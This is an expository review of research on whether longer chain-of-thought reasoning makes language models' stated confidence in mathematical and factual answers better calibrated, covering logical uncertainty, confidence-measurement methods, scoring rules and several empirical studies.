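# Does longer chain-of-thought reasoning move a language model's confidence in mathematical claims toward the truth?

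## What the question asks and how confidence is measured

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that known axioms or a known computation settle, but that the person asked has not worked out. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Mathematicians often call a conjecture very likely true decades before anyone proves it. Language models now do something similar. When asked a mathematical question, a model gives an answer and, on request, a number for how sure it is. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning first. Whether that reasoning brings the number closer to the truth is an empirical question, but understanding the experiments requires knowing what the number is about and how researchers score it.

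### A digit that nobody has computed

The usual example is a distant digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit is even or odd. Someone who knows the program but has not worked through it cannot say what the output will be. If the output depended on a hidden coin toss, thinking would not help, and they would have to look at the coin. But the digit's value follows from the definition of pi, so no observation is missing, and only computation can move a reasonable person's confidence away from one half.

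Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, extends the case to the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit, which nobody has the resources to compute. Most people would still give each of the ten possible values a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of about 0.1. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has established whether one can guess the *n*th digit better than chance in fewer than roughly *n* steps.

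Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this state of mind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. A true arithmetical statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 ought to be certain of the digit too. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a replacement, the logical inductor, which is an idealised algorithm that refines its credences as it computes.

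Such a theory needs compute-indexed credences, meaning a separate probability for each claim at each amount of computation. In Yuan's example, a reasonable credence that a large number *N* is prime is about 1/ln *N* before any test. For a number near 10<sup>100</sup>, that is 0.4%. After dividing the number by 2, 3 and 5, the credence should rise to about 1.6% if none of them divides it evenly, and drop to zero if one does. This change requires no new information from outside. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) includes the limit on computation in its definition by requiring its algorithm to return a probability for a sentence within a bounded running time, whether or not anyone could have settled the sentence by then.

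A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is the reasoning trace. The reasoning budget is the amount of this text the model may produce, given either as a number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or as a setting, such as the low, medium and high effort compared in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For one model and one problem, we can then compare the credence after no reasoning, after a thousand tokens and after thirty thousand, and ask whether the later figures are better. The comparison with trial division is limited because each correct division adds an established fact, while a page of algebra from a language model may contain a mistake and so add a falsehood.

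### Four things a confidence figure can be about

A model that reports "90% confident" on a mathematical problem could mean any of the following:

1. The claim is true.
2. The model's final answer is correct.
3. The model's proof is valid.
4. The model will manage to solve the problem.

The Poincaré conjecture shows that mathematicians can come to believe a claim well before anyone proves it. The conjecture says, roughly, that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point is a sphere, up to stretching and bending. The topologist John Morgan, whom David Corfield quotes in the discussion below Yuan's post, recalls that experts had no consensus on it before William Thurston's work on hyperbolic 3-manifolds and his broader geometrization conjecture. Afterwards they came to believe it, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on it. Grigori Perelman's proof did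 not appear until 2002 and 2003.

A hypothetical reasoning model working on the problem in the 1990s, with Thurston's results available, might sensibly assign a probability of 0.9 to the claim and 0.01 to its own chance of finding a proof. If it then wrote ten pages of argument with a fatal gap on page six and concluded "true", its final answer would be correct, since the claim is true, but the proof would be invalid and the problem would remain unsolved. A confidence of 0.9 would therefore be good for the claim but terrible for the proof.

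Confidence in a final answer also differs from credence in the claim. If the model answers "false" and is 60% sure of that answer, its credence in the claim is 0.4. Suppose a model that can run code is asked whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Before it computes anything, its credence that the digit is even should be 0.5, while its confidence that it will answer correctly may well be 0.99. The computation then moves its credence nearly to 0 or 1 but barely changes its confidence in the answer, so anyone who recorded only that confidence would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing.

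A model's confidence that it can solve a problem is about its own ability as well as the mathematics. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced an early version of this measure called P(IK), the probability that "I know". The paper sampled 30 answers to each question and trained a model on the results. A question with 20 correct samples appeared 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". Because the labels depend on how often the sampled model answers correctly, a different model would need different labels for the same questions.

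*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to reasoning models. Here *x* is the problem, *z* is the trace, *ŷ* is the answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Before thinking, a model can at best estimate P(*c* = 1 | *x*), its success rate on the problem. After thinking, it can estimate P(*c* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), the chance that this particular answer is right. The ideal confidence therefore changes. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the ideal confidence before thinking is 0.75 on every attempt, and afterwards it is 1 on the six correct attempts and 0 on the two wrong ones. Both estimates concern final answers, which are convenient to study because a program can compare them with a key, whereas a proof in ordinary prose needs a grader.

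### Reading the number off the model

Researchers obtain confidence figures in three ways. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates them with the question of who directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. If the model writes "75%" when someone asks how sure it is that David Fincher directed the film, 75% is its stated confidence. Mei and colleagues request a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer, while Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show the model its earlier answer and have it pick one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method needs no access to the model's internals. Mei and colleagues rely on it because the makers of the leading closed reasoning models generally withhold the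 data that other methods require.

Token-probability confidence does need that access. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and one can compute a confidence figure from these. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. Another method, P(True), puts the model's own answer in front of it and reads the probability of the word "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea to the stated figure itself. The model begins to write a confidence, "0.", and the experimenters look at its probabilities P(*d*) for the ten possible next digits:

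$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

A model torn equally between 8 and 9 thus gets 0.90, whichever digit it would actually have written.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If 95 of 100 runs name Fincher, the model's self-consistency is 0.95. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* uses four runs per question, and 32 on AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. Extra computation can therefore go toward either a longer trace or more traces. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) varies the number of traces and tests stated confidence and self-consistency on mathematics, separately and together.

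The numbers these methods give are not interchangeable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) applied all three to the same 50 cases per benchmark with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few cases this order could easily be due to chance. On AIME, the model got almost every problem wrong. It produced a readable stated confidence on only 3 of the 50 problems, and those averaged 0.92.

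Kim and Kang found a more awkward problem, which affects comparisons on any number of cases. They took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and kept the answers, stated confidence and correctness marks fixed. They changed only the text before the answer when they read the token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, so that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. Their models answered without long reasoning, and the questions were mostly factual. Still, a reasoning trace puts a lot of text before an answer, so a token probability read at the end of one may largely reflect that the answer follows from what the model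 has just written.

### Scoring the numbers

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the model's confidence in its *i*th answer, and let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. A model has good calibration if, of the answers it holds at 70%, about 70% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts *n* answers into groups *B*<sub>1</sub>, …, *B<sub>M</sub>* with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

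$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting one half. With *n*<sub>+</sub> correct and *n*<sub>−</sub> wrong answers,

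$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

Suppose a model answers ten problems, gives each answer a confidence of 0.9, and gets seven right. All ten answers fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. Each correct answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.07 + 2.43)/10 = 0.25. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The table compares this case with three variations.

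| Confidence in ten answers | Correct | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 7 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for all | 7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the right ones, 0.4 for the wrong ones | 7 | 0.19 | 0.055 | 1 |
| 0.9 for all | 9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case and report all three measures because of it. The model that assigns 0.4 to its wrong answers is far more useful, but its ECE is hardly better than it was for the model we began with.

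The last row matters most for experiments on reasoning. The model still assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer, but it solves two more problems, which lowers its ECE from 0.2 to zero and improves its Brier score. Longer reasoning often raises accuracy, so a larger budget can improve ECE in this way without changing the model's confidence. Mei and colleagues similarly observe that high accuracy often masks overconfidence.

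### Whether a model has credences at all

The discussion so far has assumed that a model has a credence that can be measured. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by defining a model's confidence function as its credence that an answer is correct and treating the readings as estimators of it. Keeling and Street ask whether models have credences at all.

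Keeling and Street first argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want honest models, and calibrated output alone would not make a model honest, because a model could produce it by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street take credences to be internal states that help to cause behaviour, as human degrees of belief do, and they judge the evidence that models have them inconclusive. The supporting evidence they cite comes from experiments in which a small auxiliary network uses a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But that activity might encode some attitude other than belief, or belief without degrees.

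Their doubts about measurement apply even if the credences are real. A stated figure is only one of several the model might have produced. Agreement among samples depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, so a user can increase agreement just by lowering it. They allow that sampling at the temperature used in training, with no tokens excluded, would avoid this distortion, but they still see no account of why the resulting frequencies should match a credence. Token probabilities apply to strings of text rather than to propositions, as credences do. One can add up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely", but if a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", no obvious rule combines these into one degree of belief.

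Later experiments have strengthened the case for credences somewhat. Kumaran and colleagues shifted the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction associated with high confidence, and the model declined fewer multiple-choice questions. Shifting the activity the opposite way made it decline more. This is the causal role Keeling and Street were looking for, at least on factual questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests for judgements and decisions on cases from kidney-disease screening, the game Werewolf and social-science experiments. For the most capable models, a single hidden number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well, and one stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power. Smolin and Wilder did not test mathematics, and they grant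 that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

We can interpret the measurements without settling whether a model's stated confidence expresses a belief or imitates someone who has one. If a model assigns 0.9 to ten answers and three are wrong, its confidence was 20 points too high in either case. The doubts about measurement do limit what we can conclude from a good result. If stated confidence improves with longer reasoning, showing that token probabilities or the model's decisions have also improved takes a separate test.

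## Comparing models and reasoning budgets

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked six reasoning models and closely related models that do not write long traces the same questions. They reported that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Mei and colleagues instead varied the effort setting of individual models and concluded that deeper reasoning makes them more overconfident. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a model's confidence can match its accuracy better overall even as it becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

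### Six reasoning models and their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues used models of about 32 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models are derived from Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, so the researchers compared them with Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. R1-Distill is Qwen2.5 after training on traces from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, OR1-Preview is R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning, and QwQ is Alibaba's own reasoning model. The researchers also compared GLM-Z1 with GLM-4 and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5. Qwen3 has a thinking mode that users can switch off, so they compared the model with thinking on and off. In principle this is the cleanest comparison, since the weights are the same and only the way of reasoning differs.

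The questions came in six sets of 1,000. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions. SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro contain difficult multiple-choice questions, and each supplied one set in mathematics and one in other subjects. The researchers instructed every model to work out an answer, assess the reasoning, and then choose one of ten phrases from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 usually skipped the assessment, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them begin it.

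Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better in 33 of 36 comparisons, counting a comparison in its favour only if ECE, Brier score and AUROC all improved. They give the same figure in the abstract of the NeurIPS version. The preprint's full tables, however, show four exceptions rather than three, which makes the count 32. The additional exception is the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill's ECE was 0.105, worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.094.

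A more serious problem with those tables is that the figures for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode agree to the third decimal on all four measures and all six datasets. Two different models could hardly produce 24 identical numbers, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. Without it, 26 of 30 comparisons remain, still a strong majority, but the error may well have removed the cleanest pair. On factual questions the loss is small, because the preprint reports separate results for Qwen3 with other ways of asking for confidence. When Qwen3 chose a phrase with no number attached, its thinking mode did better on all three measures. There is no second set of results for mathematics.

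Accuracy alone does not explain the gains on factual questions. GLM-Z1 answered fewer NonambigQA questions correctly than GLM-4 (57.0% against 64.0%), yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The results depended a good deal on how the researchers asked for confidence, however. When they requested a bare probability instead of a phrase, R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, hardly better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.195. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models in this test had a higher ECE than their counterparts. All four still had a higher AUROC on both datasets. The reasoning models therefore remained better at ranking their answers by confidence when the format changed, but lost much of their advantage in matching confidence to accuracy.

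### The two mathematics subsets

In the table, each arrow runs from the counterpart to the reasoning model.

| Subset and pair | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SuperGPQA, mathematics** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.485 → 0.592 | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.295 → 0.218 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | 0.485 → 0.642 | 0.230 → 0.088 | 0.295 → 0.212 | 0.621 → 0.647 |
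| Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 0.485 → 0.658 | 0.230 → 0.118 | 0.295 → 0.217 | 0.621 → 0.664 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.609 → 0.669 | 0.208 → 0.112 | 0.256 → 0.216 | 0.681 → 0.633 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.343 → 0.571 | 0.336 → 0.205 | 0.345 → 0.261 | 0.590 → 0.645 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.604 → 0.658 | 0.257 → 0.118 | 0.296 → 0.217 | 0.588 → 0.664 |
| **MMLU-Pro, mathematics** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.669 → 0.785 | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.170 → 0.121 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
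| Qwen2.5 → OR1-Preview | 0.669 → 0.820 | 0.094 → 0.086 | 0.170 → 0.107 | 0.806 → 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 0.669 → 0.833 | 0.094 → 0.047 | 0.170 → 0.094 | 0.806 → 0.871 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.802 → 0.861 | 0.067 → 0.072 | 0.131 → 0.095 | 0.794 → 0.783 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.598 → 0.809 | 0.156 → 0.036 | 0.243 → 0.110 | 0.676 → 0.776 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.787 → 0.833 | 0.083 → 0.047 | 0.155 → 0.094 | 0.708 → 0.871 |

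The Brier score improved in every row, but so did accuracy, and higher accuracy usually lowers the Brier score by itself. To separate the two, imagine a forecaster who knows only that a model solves a fraction *a* of the problems and therefore assigns *a* to every answer. The forecaster's Brier score is

$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a),$$

or 0.21 for a model that solves 70%. A model whose score is higher than this would have done better to state its average accuracy every time.

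On SuperGPQA's mathematics questions, all four counterparts fail this test. Qwen2.5-Instruct, for example, scored 0.295 where the forecaster would score 0.250. All the reasoning models except EXAONE-Deep pass by small margins (R1-Distill scored 0.218 against 0.242), so the confidence figures themselves improved. The MMLU-Pro results are less clear. Qwen2.5-Instruct beat the forecaster by 0.051 and R1-Distill beat it by 0.048, so the fall in the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.121 is about what R1-Distill's higher accuracy alone would produce. EXAONE and Qwen3 did improve against the forecaster, but the Qwen3 figures may belong to QwQ.

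AUROC fell for the GLM pair on both subsets, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the multiple-choice format. A model without long reasoning tended to report 95% confidence when its calculated answer was among the options. When it wasn't, the model tended to pick the closest option and report 85%. Both levels were too high, but the difference between them was enough to rank the model's answers fairly well. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, which seems a little harsh, since a calculated result that matches none of the options is excellent evidence of a mistake. But a model that has to produce a number or a proof on its own has no options to check its result against.

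### Doubts and alternatives in the trace

Models trained differently can differ in many ways, so Yoon and colleagues also examined how confidence changed within individual traces. They cut each trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each cut. In one example, R1-Distill had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. It correctly answered Cleisthenes at every cut. Its confidence rose when the trace stated that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when the trace ruled him out.

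This test covered only the two factual datasets, where accuracy stays nearly the same however early the reasoning stops. In most cases, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the trace. The other models showed no consistent improvement from writing out steps, and on NonambigQA their Brier score was best before they had written anything. Results on mathematical problems would be harder to interpret, because a trace cut off halfway has often not yet reached an answer, so accuracy and confidence would change together. The test also measured confidence only eleven times per trace, while other studies follow it token by token.

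To find out which parts of a trace matter, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill's traces with one part removed, then asked R1-Distill for its answer and confidence again. The results for TriviaQA were as follows.

| Trace given to R1-Distill | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
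| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

The researchers removed the self-assessment by stopping the trace early, without using GPT-4.1. Removing alternatives and backtracking worsened all three measures the most, and raised ECE on NonambigQA from 0.195 to 0.341. Yoon and colleagues conclude that calibration improves because the model explores and revises. The rise in ECE is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the cut can also remove expressions of doubt. In one of their examples, about the country that awards the Order of the Elephant, the original trace considers Sweden and Norway and repeatedly admits uncertainty. The version without alternatives has only a few sentences in favour of Denmark and no hedges, and anyone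 who read only those would reasonably become more confident. The fall in AUROC is harder to explain this way, because it means that the discarded passages contained information about which answers were right.

A further experiment supports their view. They gave the ordinary assistant models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning to imitate. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct's ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 with no change in accuracy, and GLM-4's fell from 0.150 to 0.029 while its accuracy rose by less than two points. Evidently a model doesn't need special training to benefit from this style of reasoning, at least on factual questions.

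Making the traces longer, however, did not reliably improve calibration on NonambigQA. The researchers added the word "Wait," to the end of a finished trace so that the model would continue, and repeated this for several rounds. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity. A reasoning model that has already weighed the plausible alternatives may have little left to find on a factual question, whereas extra reasoning could still help on a hard mathematical problem.

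### Competition problems and the length of traces

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested models on harder mathematics, the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They gave the models each problem five times and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100%. The models represent successive kinds of training: general instruction training, then fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces, then reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a less direct comparison because R1's training did not continue directly from V3.

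| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (instruction) | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.87 | 0.670 |
| R1-Distill-14B (traces) | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.81 | 0.847 |
| DeepCoder-14B (reinforcement) | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.80 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (instruction) | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-32B (traces) | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.90 | 0.813 |
| OR1-Preview-32B (reinforcement) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.70 | 0.928 |
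| DeepSeek-V3 (instruction) | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.80 | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement) | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.82 | 0.942 |

The average confidence column is derived from the others. A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most its ECE, so it can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE. A model reaches this limit if it is overconfident at every level of confidence. Because these models are so overconfident, the limit is probably close to their real average.

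On that reading, Qwen2.5-32B was about 85% confident and solved one problem in ten, while R1-Distill-32B was about 90% confident and solved two in three. ECE fell by about 0.5 because accuracy rose. Average confidence hardly changed, and if anything it went up. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 show the same pattern. AUROC rose in all of these cases, so the reasoning models' confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

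OR1-Preview is the exception. It solved fewer problems than R1-Distill-32B, the model it was built on, yet its ECE was lower and its AUROC much higher, so better accuracy cannot explain these improvements. Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models on multiple-choice mathematics, where OR1-Preview again had the lower ECE on both subsets, but its AUROC was also lower (0.647 against 0.677 on SuperGPQA and 0.824 against 0.842 on MMLU-Pro). The first comparison used only 60 different AIME problems, so the size of the AUROC gain there is uncertain.

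For factual questions, Zeng and colleagues found the opposite of Yoon and colleagues. ECE on SimpleQA, a set of short and obscure factual questions, rose from 0.623 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.702 for R1-Distill-32B. One reason is that the models answered different questions. Across SimpleQA and a second factual set, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times and R1-Distill-32B only 76 times. But R1-Distill-32B was also worse calibrated on the questions that both models attempted. The request for a numerical confidence may explain some of the disagreement, since much of the advantage that Yoon and colleagues found disappeared when they asked for a number.

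Zeng and colleagues also sorted answers by trace length, using GPQA (science questions) and SuperGPQA (mixed subjects) rather than AIME. Longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower confidence. ECE stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly for the smaller models. These results don't show that long reasoning makes answers worse, because the models chose the length of each trace and they write more when a question is hard.

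Suppose a model answers an easy question after 1,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time. On a hard question, it would be right 20% of the time if it stopped at 1,000 tokens, but it continues to 12,000 and is right 40% of the time. The long traces are then 40% accurate and the short ones 95%, even though the extra 11,000 tokens doubled the model's accuracy on the hard question. Confidence may likewise be low at the end of a long trace but higher than it would have been at the start. Comparing long and short traces on the same question only partly removes this bias, because an attempt that runs into trouble tends to go on longer. An experimenter therefore has to set the budget to measure the effect of length.

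### More effort and more confidence in wrong answers

Mei and colleagues set the reasoning budget for two models. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, estimated how many tokens each level allowed, and gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matching budgets. The other models in their study, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did not offer enough control over the budget. The questions came from five general benchmarks. The only mathematics was abstract algebra, one of five subjects they took from the exam collection MMLU, where all their models scored above 90% overall.

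On average, more effort brought higher accuracy and better calibration, most clearly on GPQA, where accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, an easier set, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose considerably more. Extra reasoning helps little with questions such as who received a certain award in 2010, but the models still became more confident.

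A further analysis covered only the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude, meaning that both models became more confident in their wrong answers.

Overall calibration can still improve when this happens. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which gave ten answers at 0.9 confidence and got seven right, was working at low effort, and that at high effort it gives ten answers at 0.95 and gets eight right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy then shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15.

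| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in every answer | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 8 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Confidence rose by 5 points and accuracy by 10, so the gap between them narrowed. The model's confidence moved closer to the truth on average over the ten answers, but further from it on the two that are still wrong. Those two now have a confidence of 0.95, so someone who relied on them would be worse off than before. Which figure matters depends on how the answers are used. Someone who acts on every answer without checking gains from the extra effort, but someone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check gains nothing, because AUROC is still 0.5.

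Confidence in persistent errors can rise even when a model reasons well. A perfectly calibrated reasoner might answer 100 yes-or-no questions with 0.6 confidence after brief reasoning and get 60 right. Further reasoning strengthens the case for 50 of these answers, so the reasoner raises its confidence in them to 0.9, and 45 are correct. For the other 50, it finds reasons against its original answer, switches to the opposite answer with 0.7 confidence, and gets 35 right. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, and calibration is perfect at both stages. Yet confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9 on the only questions it got wrong both times, the five errors in the first group. Looking only at questions that stayed wrong selects the cases where the further evidence happened to be misleading.

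All the answers taken together give better evidence of a fault. Mei and colleagues found that with more reasoning effort, more answers had 85% to 100% confidence, but a smaller share of the answers in that range were correct. The reasoner in the example could not produce this pattern. The SimpleQA results also suggest a fault. Mei and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a misguided line of thought, and compare this with an experiment in which people grew more confident when they had longer to think, even if their answers stayed the same. An early error that later steps build on would have this effect, but showing that this is the cause requires experiments that control the error itself.

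### A second pass over the trace

If reasoning tends to reinforce itself, it might help to use some of the reasoning budget to challenge the answer. Mei and colleagues gave the question, the trace and the answer to a fresh copy of the same model, which had to report its confidence in that answer without proposing another. They tried three instructions. Under the neutral one, the copy only had to assess the trace and the original confidence. Under the stricter one, it had to look for flaws in the trace, and under the strictest, it had to do so without seeing the original confidence. For models whose makers keep the internal reasoning private, the researchers asked for a reasoning trace in the reply, so the fresh copy may have read an explanation rather than the reasoning itself.

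The neutral instruction made calibration slightly worse on average. The two instructions to look for flaws improved it, mainly because o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became less confident on SimpleQA. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the share of answers with a confidence between 0.9 and 0.95 nearly doubled, and ECE rose, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The researchers' only explanation was that unknown details of how Anthropic built the model might be responsible.

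Mei and colleagues read the improvement in o3-mini and R1 as successful detection of flaws, but ECE cannot establish that. All of the models got fewer than 40% of the SimpleQA questions right, so an instruction that made an overconfident model less confident about everything would also have lowered its ECE. On the easier StrategyQA, the strictest instruction raised the average ECE, as one would expect from a general drop in confidence. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would distinguish the two explanations. It depends only on the order of the confidence figures, and subtracting the same amount from each leaves that order unchanged.

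None of this tested mathematics. Zeng and colleagues did something similar on AIME, asking the models to judge their confidence in a separate second turn. ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.289 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.183 to 0.076 for OR1-Preview. It rose slightly for DeepCoder and DeepSeek-R1 (from 0.136 to 0.167 for the latter). Qwen2.5-32B got nine in ten problems wrong, so any drop in confidence would have lowered its ECE. OR1-Preview's result is more encouraging because it solved about half the problems.

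### Labels that reasoning cannot work out

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied the reasoning budget more finely than Mei and colleagues, from 0 to 24,576 tokens, and reached the most negative conclusion of the four studies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports, from "low confidence" to "very high confidence", to show how sure its experts are. The researchers removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them. They also asked it to guess how the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had classified 1,053 substances and exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

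On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The early gain was ten statements and could easily be chance. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% once the model reasoned at all. The model's guesses were also too high on average, by an amount that grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens on the climate statements, and from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens on the cancer classifications.

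"Overconfidence" has a different meaning here than in the other studies. Lacombe and colleagues measured a bias in Gemini's guesses about which confidence label the expert panel had chosen. A model that answers "very high confidence" where the panel wrote "medium" has overstated the experts' confidence, but it might be quite unsure whether it guessed the label correctly. The study did not ask Gemini how sure it was of its guess.

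The task also differs from mathematics in how much reasoning can help. A model can do trial division without outside information, but it cannot deduce from a sentence about sea level which label a panel of scientists gave it, because the label depends on the state of the literature and the panel's decision. Reasoning can help a model recall relevant studies or notice cautious wording, but beyond that it adds little. With a web search, the same model's accuracy on the climate statements rose from 45.0% to 88.3%, though the search may often have found the label itself, since the reports are public and print the labels next to the statements.

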